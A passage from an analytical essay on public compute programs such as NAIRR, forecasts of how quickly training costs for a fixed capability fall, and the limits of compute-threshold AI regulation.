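Governments could narrow the gap by giving researchers access to computers. The main American effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). Allen and Taufer report that the pilot helped roughly 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, with some in every state.

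In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two organizations are still working out how the permanent resource will operate. The NSF's award for ACCESS, an older program that allocates time on shared research computers, is due to end in 2027. Researchers who rely on these programs don't yet know what will replace them.

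The $35 million award is for running the center and isn't a compute budget, but it gives a sense of scale. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. If the whole award went to training at the price per operation that Vergnes paid, it would buy about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Divided among 900 teams, it would give each about $39,000, enough for 39 runs like his.

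A public program on this scale therefore can't give researchers a model that matches the best, but it can pay for many tests of methods and experiments on open-weight models. Splitting the money suits that purpose. An academic with four GPUs would benefit far more from $39,000 of compute than from a share in one large run, unless the project publicly released the model, data and checkpoints.

Access is uneven even among universities. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Applying also takes staff time. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, for example, offered $293 million for AI in science in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later, which favors institutions that already have teams and administrators in place.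 An independent researcher may find it easier to rent a GPU than to apply.

### How many developers to expect

Someone forecasting the number of capable AI developers has to decide whether "capable" means matching the best models or reaching a fixed level of ability. Under Gundlach and colleagues' assumptions, the training cost of a fixed level falls 3.9-fold a year. The wait until a given budget can pay for it is

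years = ln(cost today / budget) / ln(3.9)

For a level that takes a $100 million training run today:

| Budget for one run | Wait |
|---|---|
| $30 million | 0.9 years |
| $10 million | 1.7 years |
| $1 million | 3.4 years |
| $10,000 | 6.7 years |
| $1,000 | 8.4 years |

The number of developers who can reach any fixed level of capability should therefore grow quickly, first among well-funded start-ups and much later among individuals. The waits could be shorter if others can reproduce Magic's savings on code, which amount to almost three years of progress at this rate. The waits could also be longer if labs publish less, or if the capability depends on private data and expensive reinforcement learning that don't get cheaper at the same pace.

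None of this implies that more developers will reach the frontier. Reaching it has been getting more expensive, and agents may help the leading labs most. When cheap models catch up on a benchmark, forecasters should expect more people to have last year's frontier abilities, but that alone is no reason to expect more leading labs.

### Rules based on compute

Many existing and proposed AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁵ in the European Union. The largest runs by Magic, Arcee and Ricursive each used less than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models also fall below the US threshold.

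A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years and about 6 × 10²³ in five. Starting from Vergnes's price and allowing for cheaper hardware, the run in five years would cost roughly $70,000. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to keep covering that ability, but the rule would eventually apply to university groups and hobbyists, who are much harder to monitor than a few companies with huge data centers.

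Compute rules are better suited to gaining time. The developers that spend the most usually reach a dangerous ability first, and Gundlach and colleagues call the period before others catch up a "governance window", when large organizations can learn to handle the ability safely. Based on the table of waits, this window might last a year or two before a well-funded start-up catches up, and several years before an individual does. It might be much shorter once somebody releases the weights of a model with that ability. A rule based on a company's total research spending would also cover a lab that reached the frontier with a small final run.

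Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulators may eventually have to control data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as well. Those controls would hurt small teams most, because they rely on published methods and open data, while large labs could continue their research in private. The controls would also be hard to enforce. Barnett estimates that about half of the important pretraining methods he studied needed no more than eight H100s, so many people could still discover new ones even under a strict limit on compute.
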